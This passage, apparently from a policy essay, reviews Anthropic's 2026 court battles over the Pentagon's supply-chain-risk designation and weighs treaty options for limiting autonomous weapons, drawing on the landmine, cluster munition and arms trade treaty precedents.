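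The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It has won so far in California. Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI, Fortune (2026) reported. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also thought that a Pentagon that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep seeking a contract with the company after taking action against it.

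Anthropic has done worse in Washington, where three appeals judges declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, MeriTalk reports. At a hearing in May, the judges again seemed sceptical of the company's case.

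Because of the split, both sides could claim to be right in the autumn. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Lin's ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and Michael had said in June that the department was about two thirds of the way through replacing the company's software.

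Neither court has decided whether a company may limit what a military does with its product. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* says this question started the conflict. The White House has tried to settle the question with the June memorandum, which requires contracts to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Nguyen and Horowitz note that many people see that clause as a response to Anthropic.

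The dispute shows that Pentagon officials were prepared to face lawsuits and spend months replacing a model they liked rather than accept someone else's limit on autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further and took their decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon was insisting on its right to decide, and Directive 3000.09 still applied to whatever it decided.

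A supplier's refusal is also a weak limit. It works only if every capable company refuses, and each knows that a competitor could take the contract. Many autonomous weapons don't need a model like Claude. The software that steers a drone into a tank runs on a small chip, and dozens of companies can write it.

### Treaties without the great powers

States that want binding rules before 2028 would have to look outside the CCW, as states have done twice before. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not agree to a ban. That October Canada invited all willing countries to return by December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did so that month. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and it produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

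States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty that states were negotiating by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The assembly also set up the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

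The mine ban had some effect even on countries that did not join. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and most of the legal trade in them ended. In 2016 the last American company making cluster munitions stopped producing them, partly because of political pressure. But this restraint did not last once a large war began. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both heavily.

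A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on states outside it than the landmine ban has had. Mines are easy to recognise, and photographs of people maimed by them helped make their use shameful. After a drone strike, nobody may know whether software or a person chose the target, so it is harder to shame anyone. Members could still refuse to buy, build, finance or export autonomous weapons, and they could agree on a definition of them, which states in the CCW have never done. If enough European states joined, arms companies that hope to sell to them would have a reason to design drones that need a person's approval to attack.

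Such a treaty would not change the choices facing Russia and Ukraine, or the United States and China, unless both sides of a rivalry signed it. It might also lose the members that matter most, because the countries near Russia that left the mine treaty would have the same reason to leave this one.

The great powers have accepted one narrow limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. Neither leader wanted to hand over that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, as with the ban on blinding lasers.

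Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The two-year mandate makes that harder because a government unsure about breaking with the great powers can say it is waiting for the experts. If treaty supporters wait and a single state then rejects the draft in late 2028, a separate treaty that moved as fast as the landmine ban would open for signature around the start of 2030.
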